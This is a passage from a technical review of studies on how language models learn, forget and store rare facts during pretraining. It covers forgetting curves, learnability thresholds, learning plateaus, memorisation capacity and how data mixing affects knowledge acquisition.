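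This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that models learn rare facts only once they are more mature. However, the earliest checkpoint had already been trained on 170 billion tokens, so the experiment doesn't cover the beginning of training, when a model is still learning basic English. The passages also described things like imaginary governments, which a reader can follow without specialist training. The experiment didn't test technical passages, such as one on the chemistry of lacquer, which might mean little to a model that has not yet learned any chemistry.

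Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, found that later checkpoints learned new facts less well. They took different OLMo checkpoints and trained them further on biomedical abstracts mixed with a version of the same invented passages. The later checkpoints improved less on the invented facts, and their scores on six general benchmarks fell more. The pattern held at other learning rates and batch sizes and with ordinary web text.

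Their explanation concerns the feed-forward layers, where earlier research located much of a model's factual knowledge. As pretraining went on, the models relied on a narrower set of the vectors stored in these layers, so new text may keep overwriting the same few. When the researchers boosted the least active half of the vectors in a fully pretrained model, it learned more new facts and forgot less, though it still did worse than a model from the middle of pretraining.

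The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Chang and colleagues measured the rise immediately after an exposure, while Kim and colleagues measured the proportional improvement left at the end of their training, after some forgetting. A late checkpoint could gain as much from each exposure as an early one but keep less of it. Chang and colleagues' constant-rate runs offer only weak evidence for this. The last checkpoint forgot exact sentences slightly faster than the first, but it forgot the combined sentences more slowly. Neither group found that more pretraining helped a model absorb new facts. Models from the middle of pretraining did finish with the best scores on the invented facts in Kim and colleagues' tests, but early models had started from a lower level because they were worse at predicting text in general.

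### When exposures are too far apart

If the gap between exposures is longer than the forgetting time, the model loses everything it gained from one exposure before it reaches the next. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap at which a model can still learn a fact the learnability threshold. They argue that if a fact's exposures are farther apart than this, the model never accumulates knowledge of it, however long training lasts. A longer run on the same mix of text would contain more documents that state the fact, but they would be just as far apart. Chang and colleagues also suggest that larger and more varied datasets help mainly by bringing more facts within the threshold.

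A training run of 2 trillion tokens, with 4 million tokens per step, has 500,000 steps. If the documents containing a fact are evenly spaced, a fact in 5,000 documents recurs every 100 steps (0.4 billion tokens), and a fact in 50 documents recurs every 10,000 steps (40 billion tokens). The table applies the fitted curves for differently worded passages and exact test sentences at about 500 billion tokens.

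| Model | Forgetting time | Gain left after 100 steps | Gain left after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 234 billion tokens | 58% | 16% |
| 1 billion parameters | 13 billion tokens | 39% | none |

The common fact recurs well within the threshold in both models. The rare fact, with a gap of 40 billion tokens between exposures, is also within the threshold in the larger model, where estimates of the threshold across all checkpoints and kinds of sentence range from 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. In the smaller model, the estimates range from 13 billion to 135 billion tokens, and five of the twelve are below 40 billion, two of them only slightly. Whether the smaller model could accumulate the rare fact therefore depends on which estimate is right.

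Even a fact within the threshold may not gain enough probability for the model to state it. Suppose each exposure doubles the probability of the right answer, and each gain then fades separately along the curve for the larger model. The common fact would rise from a probability of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2 after about 50 exposures, only one percent of the way through the run. The rare fact also gets 50 exposures, but they are spread over the whole run. Its probability would stop building up after about five of them, because the oldest gains would then be disappearing as fast as new ones arrived. It would peak at about 2.6 times its starting value after each exposure and fall to about 1.3 times before the next. In this simple calculation, the model learns only the common fact, and the only difference between the two is how far apart their exposures are.

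The calculation goes beyond what anyone has measured. Chang and colleagues tracked retention after ten exposures close together. They did not follow facts whose exposures were thousands of steps apart, or test whether the models could write out the answers. They warn that the real threshold may differ from their forgetting times and may vary from fact to fact, for example because other documents state related or conflicting facts. If forgetting slows before a fact is completely lost, there may be no sharp threshold.

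Real exposures aren't evenly spaced either. If developers shuffle the documents at random, about one gap in ten for the rare fact will be shorter than 1,000 steps and about one in twelve will be longer than 25,000. A model could learn a rare fact from several documents that happen to come close together and then lose it. However, Bordt and colleagues found that repeated questions had the strongest effect when the copies were spread throughout training, even compared with copies near the end. Simply adding up fading gains doesn't predict this, so spacing may have a benefit that the calculation leaves out.

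Bordt and Pawelczyk tried to find out how much text a model needs to learn a fact over a full training run. They took four of Chang and colleagues' passages, had a language model write 10,000 versions of each, and used a control program to decide how many to insert. Every 1,000 steps, the program checked the average probability of the right answers. It doubled the number of inserted texts if the probability was below target and halved the number if it was above, although the researchers later limited the size of these changes. By the end of the run, the model answered 25 percent of the questions about the passages correctly. Each passage took up about 0.003 percent of the training data, or some 6.5 million tokens. If the versions averaged 300 tokens, that is more than 20,000 exposures to each passage.

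That is far more than the 50 exposures in the calculation above, so the assumption that each exposure doubles the probability may be much too optimistic for a model of this size. But the figure is not the minimum needed, because the target rose slowly throughout training and the program cut back the text whenever the model learned faster than the target. Much of the text went into maintaining knowledge that the model would otherwise have lost. The same amount of text concentrated in the last part of the run might have produced better recall. The researchers add that machine-written versions may be less informative than natural documents.

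### Frequent and rare entities in continued pretraining

Continued pretraining means training a finished model further on new text, usually to update what it knows. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, used it to track real facts about 100 people and places, half of them frequent in OLMo's training data and half less frequent. They gathered the latest versions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages about these people and places and trained three models on them for ten passes. After each pass, the models answered ten questions about each person or place. Each answer's score was the share of the correct answer's words that it contained.

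The training loss fell steadily, but the scores did not rise steadily. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's average score rose from 41 percent to 49 percent by the second pass and then declined. Mousavi and colleagues counted an entity as acquired when its score reached 60 percent and as forgotten when it dropped below that. By this measure, the models repeatedly acquired and forgot the frequent entities, and OLMo forgot as many as seven in a single pass. The models acquired few of the less frequent entities and soon forgot most of those few.

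More training did not stabilise the facts. The researchers trained a small Llama model for 100 passes on just the main page for each entity. Its score peaked at 37 to 38 percent between the third and fifth passes and then settled at 20 to 23 percent.

The contrast between frequent and rare entities is partly due to the 60 percent pass mark. OLMo started at 49 percent on the frequent entities and 33 percent on the others. At its best checkpoint it had gained 7 points on the frequent entities and 9 on the others, which left the others at 42 percent, still well short of 60. The two Llama models also improved by nearly equal amounts on both groups. On average, then, the models gained as much on the less frequent entities, but rarely enough to pass. They could use the information when it was in the prompt. Given the right page, OLMo scored 64 percent on the frequent entities and 61 percent on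 the others.

The experiment also differs greatly from pretraining from scratch. The models had already finished pretraining and learned to follow instructions. The researchers used LoRA, which keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. They also used batches of two sequences, while Chang and colleagues used 2,048. Even a reduction from 2,048 to 128 had made forgetting far faster in OLMo. Ten passes over the same few thousand pages, with no other text mixed in, put much more pressure on a model's existing knowledge than a stream of new, varied documents does. Some of the updated facts may also have contradicted what the models had learned before.

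Finally, the less frequent entities were not very rare. Each appeared in at least 1,000 documents, which would be about once every 500 steps in the 2-trillion-token run above. A particular fact about an entity would come up less often, but the experiment doesn't show how often. The experiment is good evidence that a model can lose a fact while its training loss keeps improving, but we can learn little from it about facts that appear in only a few dozen documents.

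## At what point in a training run do rare facts appear?

*LMEnt* provides checkpoints from whole training runs and a record of the steps at which each entity appeared in the training data, but only for small models trained on English Wikipedia.

### Following facts through Wikipedia

LMEnt trained models with 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The training text was Wikipedia, 3.6 billion tokens split into 10.5 million passages. Every passage was tagged with its entities and matched to the training step that used it, so the researchers could look up when a model trained on text about any entity.

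The researchers tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps on PopQA, a set of questions about roughly 11,000 entities of widely varying popularity. They turned each question into an unfinished sentence, such as "Funny or Die Presents airs on the TV network". They counted a fact as learned if the model correctly finished at least one sentence linking the fact's two entities.

For each interval of 20,000 steps, the researchers grouped facts by how many passages had mentioned both of a fact's entities, leaving out facts with no such passage. They then measured the share of each group that the model had learned since the last test and the share it had forgotten.

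The model learned many facts in the first 20,000 steps and kept learning and forgetting facts after that. The largest share of learning came in the last interval. In total, the model learned 8 percent of the rare facts, which appeared in 1 to 10 passages. It also forgot 5.2 percent of the facts that appeared in more than 1,000 passages. The model both learned and forgot a larger share of frequent facts than of rare ones, and its net gain was also larger for frequent facts.

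The researchers counted passages within a single interval, so these groups don't correspond directly to document frequency. An interval covers about 18 percent of Wikipedia, so a fact that appears ten times in one interval would appear about 55 times in a full pass. The lowest group includes facts that appear anywhere from once to several dozen times in a full pass, so the 8 percent figure doesn't show the result for the very rarest.

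The researchers leave open why a model would forget a fact whose entities have just appeared together a thousand times. If the percentages are shares of all the facts in a group, part of the explanation may be that a model can only forget what it knows. If a model knows 5 out of 100 rare facts and 70 out of 100 frequent ones, then forgets one in twenty of the facts it knew in each group, it will have forgotten 0.25 percent of all the rare facts and 3.5 percent of all the frequent ones, even though the rate of forgetting was the same. A very small change in probability can also make the model get a fact wrong that it only just got right before.

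The high share of learning in the last interval may not mean that models learn facts late. Some of it could be relearning, because a fact that the model forgot and then regained counts as learned again. The late gains could also come from repetition if the model was trained for six passes through Wikipedia, but the paper is unclear about whether it was. The text mentions intervals up to step 100,000, or about one pass, while the captions name a model trained for six.

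The learning rate might also matter. The researchers found no link between it and acquisition, since the rate fell after the first 1,000 steps while acquisition was highest at the end. But a lower rate slows forgetting, so the model may have kept more of what it learned late in the run. Larger runs often end with an annealing phase like Olmo 3's, which combines a lower rate with specially chosen text, and both could contribute to late gains. The LMEnt models had no such change of text.

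LMEnt runs also end very early by the standards of larger models. One pass through Wikipedia contains about as many tokens as the first 860 of Olmo 3's 1.4 million steps. LMEnt's batches were 128 times smaller than Olmo 3's. In Chang, Park and colleagues' experiment with invented facts, smaller batches made models forget faster, so LMEnt models probably lose facts more easily than large models do.

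The LMEnt models also stayed weak on rare facts. They correctly answered 66 percent of the PopQA questions whose two entities often appear together, but only 7.4 percent of all the questions. Larger models did better than smaller ones on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but hardly any better on rarer facts.

### The plateau before individual facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) invented all the facts, which gave them more control over their experiment. They generated short biographies of imaginary people, each with a name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and current home. The order and wording of the attributes varied randomly between biographies. For each person, they trained the models on 20 of the 25 wordings of each attribute and kept the other five for testing, so a model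 couldn't pass by repeating a memorised sentence. Most of their models had 44 million parameters.

The models learned in three phases. In the first, which was very short, they learned which answers were possible. There were 100 subjects of study, for example, so a model that had learned the list but nothing about the person would give each subject a probability of 1 percent. In the second phase, the loss stayed at the level of such a model. The models began to link people to their own attributes only in the third phase, when accuracy rose from near zero.

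The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. Doubling the number of people in the data halves how often each one appears, which suggests that the plateau ended once each person had appeared a roughly fixed number of times. Zucchet and colleagues think this supports a statistical explanation, in which a model needs several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the attributes belong to that person. The three phases also appeared at different learning rates and batch sizes, in models with up to 400 million parameters, and in a model with a different architecture.

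The models changed during the plateau, even though their scores did not. Language models use a mechanism called attention to weight earlier tokens when they predict the next one. To recall where someone was born, a model must give weight to the person's name. In the first phase, the models gave little weight to names and more to words that indicate the type of attribute. For example, "was born in" is enough to predict that a city comes next. The weight on names then rose throughout the plateau.

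To test whether this change mattered, the researchers saved a model's attention patterns at several points in training and used them to train new models from scratch. A new model given patterns from after the plateau learned without a plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 made learning slower than patterns from an untrained model did. The researchers argue that, until attention links answers to names, the training signal from a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant tokens, so the model stores little about the person.

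If this is right, a fact that appears only before the end of the plateau is probably lost. Zucchet and colleagues go further, saying that the final model does not retain data from before that point. They also found that the models started giving confident wrong answers about people who were not in the training data as soon as they began to recall real entries. A tester therefore can't treat a model's growing confidence as a sign that it has acquired a particular fact.

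### How common facts affect rare ones

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. The researchers numbered the people from 1 to N and set the probability that a biography was about person i to

$$p_i = \frac{i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} j^{-\alpha}}$$

Everyone appears equally often when α is 0, and at α = 1 the distribution is the Zipfian one described earlier. In runs of 16,000 steps, the plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people.

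With 64,000 people and an α of 0.7, the most common person appears about 700 times as often as in an even distribution, and the rarest about a third as often. Seeing the common people often gets the model through the plateau sooner, and the attention patterns it develops on them also work for everyone else, so it starts learning about the rarest people earlier. After the plateau, however, it learns about them more slowly because it sees them less often. When α was raised above the best values, the plateau grew longer again, probably because the model overfitted to a few very common people.

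The α that gave the best final results was higher with more people or fewer training steps, because the plateau then took up more of the run. The researchers got still better results by training a model on a small group of people first and then on everyone equally, which shortened the plateau without making anyone rare afterwards.

Zucchet and colleagues speculate that natural text produces the same plateau for tasks that depend on a new mechanism forming inside the model, but this isn't certain. There is some sign that models trained on natural text also learn general patterns before particular facts. When models compare two entities, such as two countries by area, their answers at first reflect how often each entity appears in the training text. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* reports that this phase was visible within the first 200 steps of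 OLMo 2's training on seven of nine tasks.

Web text contains many famous people and places, so a large model should learn how to recall facts early. If so, the plateau delays rare facts only near the start of the run. This would also help explain why two studies got different results. Zucchet and colleagues switched the training data from one group of people to another and found that models learned facts about new people more easily as training went on. Chang, Park and colleagues found no such improvement, but their earliest checkpoint could probably already recall many facts.

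### How the test changes the date

Researchers studied when models learn different things before they had good tools for tracing facts. For *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), Chang, Tu and Bergen trained a 124-million-parameter model five times and tracked its predictions for a million tokens of text it had not trained on. After 100 steps, the models wrote almost nothing but "the", commas and full stops. Their predictions then came to resemble those based on common two-word sequences, then three-word sequences, and so on.

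The models learned frequent tokens earlier and were less likely to forget them. The timing was also very consistent across runs, with a token's learning curve in one run typically closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93 percent of other tokens' curves. Most of these tokens were ordinary words rather than answers to factual questions, so the study offers support only by analogy for the idea that models learn rare facts later.

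Chang, Tu and Bergen measured the loss in bits, which they call surprisal. They counted a token as acquired when its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to its lowest point in the run. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives about 15.6 bits. If a token's surprisal eventually falls to 5.6 bits, a probability of about 1 in 50, it counts as acquired at 10.6 bits, when its probability is only about 1 in 1,550. In a completion test, the same token would usually count as acquired much later, or never.

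*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025), a study of real facts, also shows how much the choice of test matters. It tested 160 facts on a finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and on 40 of its checkpoints, taken 5,000 steps apart over roughly the first 30 percent of the run. For 47 of the facts, the answer was a person's name, such as the director of a film. The paper calls the other 113 location-based, although some of the answers are languages or sports.

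The model ranked the right answer first for 80 percent of the location-based facts by step 25,000, or about 105 billion tokens. It did not reach 80 percent for names until step 70,000, or about 290 billion tokens, and its scores for names rose and fell more along the way. From about step 65,000, the right name was among the model's top ten candidates much more often than it was ranked first. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model had identified the relevant candidates fairly early but still had to learn to rank them.

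Many names would therefore seem to be learned earlier if a test accepted any of the model's top ten answers instead of only its first. The researchers scored only the first token, which may be just a director's first name, so requiring the full answer could make the dates later.

Most of these facts were well known, so rarity probably doesn't explain why the names came later. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places, which gives a name more competitors. By the same logic, a model could correctly answer a test question about a rare fact with few plausible wrong answers before one about a more common fact with many. The study can't show when the model acquired rare facts, but it shows that a large model can recall many famous ones within the first tenth of its run.

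The gap between checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can tell when a model learned a fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) examines whether a model becomes able to use a fact in different tasks at the same time. It covers 235 facts and 102 checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, with pretraining checkpoints about 7,000 steps apart. The gain from each exposure to a fact fades fastest at first, so a model could become able to answer a question about a rare fact and lose that ability between two checkpoints.

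### Does rare mean late?

On average, models acquire rare facts later than common ones. This may be because the relevant text comes late in the run, even if the model learns the fact soon after seeing it. Or the text may first appear early, but the model needs several more exposures before it can recall the fact.

If developers shuffle the training documents at random, and k of them state a fact, the model will see the m-th of these documents, on average, after a fraction of the run equal to

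$$\frac{m}{k+1}$$

The table gives this fraction for facts of different frequencies. It assumes that each document appears once and ignores forgetting.

| Documents that state the fact | First exposure | Fifth exposure | Twentieth exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | never | never |
| 10 | 9% | 45% | never |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

If the model needed only one exposure to learn a fact, it would usually acquire a fact that appears in ten documents within the first tenth of the run. Only facts in one or two documents would often come late, and their timing would depend mostly on chance. If the model needed 20 exposures, it would never acquire the fact in ten documents. Facts in 20 to 40 documents would tend to come in the second half of the run, and those in hundreds would still come early. In this simple picture, rare facts come late only if they appear in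 slightly more documents than the model needs, and the model never acquires rarer ones.

Forgetting makes the pattern less tidy, because some rare facts will appear in the middle of a run and be gone by the end.

The clearest evidence that models need many exposures comes from Zucchet and colleagues' experiments. In their standard runs, anyone could appear in the training data from the start, yet the models took a long time to recall facts about any of them. The LMEnt results fit a mixture of the two explanations. The model learned facts of all frequencies in the intermediate intervals as well as at the end, so it learned some rare facts before the last part of the run. But LMEnt reports results for groups of facts in each interval, so it doesn't show how many times a given fact had appeared before the model learned it.

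Their records could show why a model first answers some rare facts correctly only late in the run. For each of these facts, a researcher could count the earlier passages that state it. If the fact first appeared shortly before the model learned it, the order of the data caused the delay, but if many earlier passages stated it, the model needed repeated exposure to learn it.

Under either explanation, a checkpoint from the middle of a run can already hold some rare facts, lack others that the finished model will have, and hold a few that the finished model will have lost. Testing that checkpoint therefore may not show which rare facts the finished model will hold.

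## Why do some models never learn a rare fact, however long they train?

Some models never learn a rare fact because more frequent material takes up their limited capacity. Continuing the same training would not help, but a larger model can learn some of these facts from the same text. A model may also lack a rare fact only because its training stopped too soon, in which case more training would help.

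### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured in bits how much knowledge a model can hold. Specifying the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds takes one bit, and specifying one of 100 equally likely answers takes about 6.6.

They trained models with 1 million to half a billion parameters on nothing but short biographies of imaginary people, like those that Zucchet and colleagues later used. The details were random, so a model could not work them out. For somebody who knows the lists of possible values but nothing about the person, one person's details amount to 47.6 bits. The researchers could therefore calculate how much a model had stored from its remaining loss:

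$$\text{bits per parameter} = \frac{N\,(47.6 - \ell) + \text{bits stored about names}}{P}$$

N is the number of people, P is the number of parameters, and ℓ is the model's average loss on one person's details, in bits. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 47.6 bits and has stored nothing, so a model with a loss of 10 bits has stored 37.6 bits about each person.

After 1,000 exposures to each person, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The number and width of a model's layers made little difference. After 100 exposures, the best models stored only about 1 bit per parameter. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore learn the names and details of about 3.8 million such people if each appeared 1,000 times, and roughly half as many if each appeared 100 times.

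Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, found similar limits for real facts from company records and Wikidata. The number of facts a model could learn grew in proportion to its size. It also grew with the number of passes through the data, but levelled off at about 1,000. A model given 10 percent more facts than its estimated ceiling could not learn them all even in 3,000 passes. Extrapolating from models with at most half a billion parameters, the researchers estimate that learning all 15 billion facts in Wikidata in 100 passes would take about a trillion parameters.

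The exact limit on how much a model can memorize is uncertain. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated it at about 3.6 bits per parameter, using random data that contained no patterns to learn. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) argues that both this study and the one by Lu and colleagues used too little computation to reach the maximum on larger datasets, so the true figure may be higher.

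At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. Yet Calderon and colleagues found that even the Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters lacked 23 percent of the Wikipedia facts in their benchmark, which a shortage of total space can't easily explain.

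Some models never learn a rare fact partly because most training text is about other things. In another of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, only an eighth of the tokens came from the biographies they tested. The rest described 100 million other imaginary people, so many that the average one appeared less than once. After 100 exposures to each tested person, the models had stored about a twentieth of what they stored after 100 exposures without the extra text. Even after 1,000 exposures, they had stored less than that 100-exposure baseline, by a factor of 1.3. When the extra text instead repeated the details of just 1,000 people, it did not reduce how much the models stored about the tested people. Adding a special marker before every tested biography, similar to a web address that identifies a page as coming from Wikipedia, cut the loss from twentyfold to twofold.

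Longer training made up for most of the loss in that experiment. But the extra text contained little that the models could learn, since few of the people in it appeared more than once. Ordinary web text, by contrast, is full of patterns, so a model can nearly always get a little better at predicting it.

### Facts mixed with web text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed similar biographies with ordinary web text. Each biography gave five details about a person, in a random order and with varied wording. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as one about a person's birthplace, and counted only exact answers as correct.

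In the first experiment, models with 14 million to 410 million parameters each trained on 32 billion tokens. Biographies of 320,000 people made up between 10 and 40 percent of the text. At each percentage, recall of the biographies stayed near zero until models reached a certain size, then jumped to more than 60 percent. That size was larger when biographies made up less of the text.

The mixing ratio had a similar effect. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25 percent of the data or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30 percent. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, went from almost no recall when biographies made up 30 percent of the data to 80 percent recall when they made up 40 percent. Models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The jumps also appeared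 in the models' loss, so the strict scoring didn't cause them.

Training longer barely helped. The researchers kept the biographies at 20 percent of the data and extended training to 512 billion tokens. Both models still recalled almost nothing by the end, although the smaller one had trained on each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times.

The models had enough capacity to store the biographies. If each person's details take about 47 bits, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, 320,000 people take about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 million parameters could hold up to 140 million bits. The biographies also weren't rare by the standards of web text. Each made up about one in every 1.6 million tokens, and at that rate a run as long as Olmo 3's would contain more than 30,000 copies of each biography.

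Gu and colleagues also measured how the mixing ratio affected the training time needed to learn the biographies. When biographies made up more than 40 percent of the data, halving their share roughly doubled the number of steps, so the model needed about the same number of exposures. Below 40 percent, the number of steps rose much faster as the share fell. At 25 percent, the smaller model needed more than twice as many steps as an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios predicted.

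Deleting biographies could increase the number of facts a model learned. The model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when trained on biographies of all 1.28 million people. When the researchers kept a random half of the people, so that each appeared more often, its accuracy rose to 37 percent. Accuracy was 40 percent when they kept 56 percent of the people, but almost zero when they kept 62.5 percent. In a test with real Wikipedia biographies, the researchers added short summaries that listed only a person's name, birth date and occupation. This made each of those facts appear more often without increasing the biographies' total share of the data, and the model learned up to 20 times as many facts.

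### Why the space goes to other text

Gu and colleagues compare a model with limited capacity to someone packing a knapsack. The model achieves the lowest possible loss by storing the information that reduces the loss most per bit.

Suppose that a fact comes up in a fraction f of the model's predictions. Storing one more bit of the answer lowers the average loss by f bits. The model could instead use that bit to predict web text better. Gu and colleagues assume that the loss on web text falls as a power law:

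$$L_{\text{web}}(M) = C + A M^{-\alpha}$$

M is the capacity that the model uses for web text, and C, A and α are constants. One more bit then lowers this loss by about αA/M^(α+1). If the facts are a small part of the data, storing one is worthwhile only when

$$f > \frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

The right-hand side falls as the model grows, because a large model has already learned the patterns that help most with web text, and the next pattern helps less. So some facts that aren't worth storing in a small model are worth storing in a larger one. The formula describes a model trained as well as possible, so it has no term for the length of training.

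To test the formula, the researchers divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies, and found the frequency below which each model recalled less than 80 percent. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152, close to the exponent of 1.283 they had predicted from how the loss on web text fell with size. In these tests, a model ten times as large could learn biographies that appeared about a fourteenth as often.

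They found a similar pattern in finished Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, using PopQA questions and measuring each subject's popularity by page views. Larger models maintained at least 60 percent accuracy on less popular subjects, though how much size helped differed between the families. Page views are a rough guide to frequency, so this is weaker evidence than the test with biographies.

The jumps were sudden because every biography in the main experiments appeared equally often, so they all became worth storing at about the same point. Real facts vary in frequency and difficulty, so Gu and colleagues expect less obvious jumps in real datasets, even though each fact has its own threshold. This may be why Smith and colleagues found that recall of scholarly references improved smoothly with size. An average over thousands of facts can rise gradually even if each one goes from unknown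 to known quite abruptly.

### Frequency times contribution

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, reached a similar rule by a different route. They began with a standard formula for how loss depends on the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

$$L(N, D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

With unlimited data, the last term disappears but the middle one remains. A small model should therefore never reach the loss that a sufficiently large model reaches with limited data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not hold for unlimited data, so they treat this as motivation for their experiments, not as proof.

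To find out what the small model fails to learn, they studied a simple network trained on a mixture of tasks. Each task depends on several features of the input, and some features contribute more to the right answer than others. The network has room for a fixed number of features. The researchers proved that it reaches the lowest loss by keeping the features with the highest values of

$$\text{share of the data that comes from the task} \times \text{contribution of the feature}$$

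In this example, a common task makes up 95 percent of the data and a rare task makes up 5 percent. In each task, the first feature contributes 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9, and so on. The table ranks the six most valuable features.

| Rank | Feature | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.95 × 1 | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.95 × 1/4 | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.95 × 1/9 | 0.106 |
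| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.95 × 1/16 | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.05 × 1 | 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.95 × 1/25 | 0.038 |

A network with room for four features uses all four for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. It could learn the rare task if it trained on that task alone, but more training on this mixture won't help. A network with room for five features also learns the rare task's first feature, which is worth 0.050, because the common task's fifth feature is worth only 0.038. The rare task's second feature is worth 0.0125 and ranks tenth overall, so a network needs room for ten features to learn it.

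Slightly increasing the rare task's share of the data can have the same effect as enlarging the network. If the share rises from 5 to 6 percent, the rare task's first feature is worth 0.060, which is more than the common task's fourth feature, worth just under 0.059. A network with room for four features would then learn something about the rare task.

The rule also suggests that complicated rare tasks are the hardest to learn. If the rare task instead depended on ten features that contributed 0.1 each, each feature would be worth only 0.005. The network would need room for 14 features before it learned even one of them, and for some of these tasks, learning a few features is useless until the network has learned most of them.

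Huang and colleagues tested the rule with 32 tasks and networks of different widths, and it predicted well which tasks each network learned. When they trained some of the networks ten times longer, for a million steps, those networks still didn't learn the tasks that didn't fit.

### How common text overwrites rare tasks

The rule describes the end result of training, but even a large network has to learn a rare task from widely spaced examples. Huang and colleagues argue that larger networks can do this because training on common tasks disturbs them less.

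Each batch changes a network only to the extent that the network still predicts the batch badly. A large network soon learns nearly everything it can about the common tasks, so batches from those tasks cause only small changes. A small network leaves much of the common tasks unlearned, so batches from those tasks keep changing its parameters and undo what it learned from the last rare example.

Huang and colleagues work out an extreme case in which two tasks compete for a single artificial neuron. If a rare example turns the neuron slightly towards the rare task, then after G common examples the remaining turn is approximately

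$$\theta_G \approx (1 - 2\eta)^G\, \theta_0$$

Here θ₀ is the turn just after the rare example and η is the learning rate. When η is 0.001, 82 percent of the turn remains after 100 common examples and 14 percent after 1,000. If the network has a second neuron, each task can have its own neuron, and the network keeps what it learned about the rare one. The gains that Chang and colleagues measured in real language models fade much more slowly over long gaps, so the formula illustrates the mechanism but shouldn't be used to predict how long a model will remember a fact.

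The researchers tested this explanation by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying the missing examples in a single batch, so that the total number of examples stayed the same. Small networks briefly learned the task but lost it before the next batch that contained it, while large networks kept some of the gain each time and built on it.

Lu and colleagues found that small language models overwrote earlier facts when trained on one type of fact after another. A model trained only on book authors learned 76 percent of them. When the researchers then trained it on the longitudes of companies, its recall of the authors fell to zero. Pretraining mixes its text far more evenly, so the loss is usually much less drastic. But Lu and colleagues suggest that rare facts that appear only early in a run could be lost in a similar way.

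### The test in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. They trained each model on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, or about 50,000 steps, and inserted examples of an invented task at a controlled frequency.

The researchers assigned each of 100 random words a different hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model received two of the words and had to predict a label showing whether the first had the lower number. In the addition task, it had to predict the word whose number was the sum of the two words' numbers, minus 100 if the sum was 100 or more. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs. The researchers used half for training and held back the rest to test whether a model had learned the hidden numbers or only memorised the pairs.

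The frequency of the inserted examples ranged across runs from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or roughly a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the less frequent tasks much better than smaller models, on the training pairs and the held-back ones. In the addition task, only larger models that saw frequent examples went on to learn the general rule.

The researchers also checked whether small models were merely slower by comparing each model's loss on the comparison task with its loss on ordinary text. With between ten and a hundred examples per batch, all the models followed almost the same curve, and larger models just moved along it faster. With one example per batch, the smaller models left the curve one after another and their loss on the task levelled off, while the larger models kept improving. This is the study's best evidence that small models can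 fail to learn something rather than just learn it later. But a plateau within 50,000 steps doesn't prove that a model would never have learned the task, and Olmo 3's pretraining was nearly 30 times as long.

The researchers also varied the spacing of the examples while keeping their overall frequency the same, inserting 1 example every batch, 10 every 10 batches, 20 every 20, 50 every 50, or 100 every 100. The results were almost identical with short gaps, but the models did worse with longer ones. Bordt and colleagues also found that spreading out repeated text helps.

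Finally, they measured how ordinary text affected the neurons that mattered most to the comparison task. They compared the direction in which the text pushed these neurons with the direction that would improve the task, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The average was almost exactly 0 in the 1-billion-parameter model. In the 20-million-parameter model, it was 0.10 and varied greatly from batch to batch. Ordinary text therefore affected the task in the small model, mostly at random, but had little effect on it in the larger one.

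### Why size hardly helped with rare facts in LMEnt

The results from *LMEnt* seem to conflict with the idea that size helps mainly with rare material. In that study, size helped with frequent facts but hardly with rare ones.

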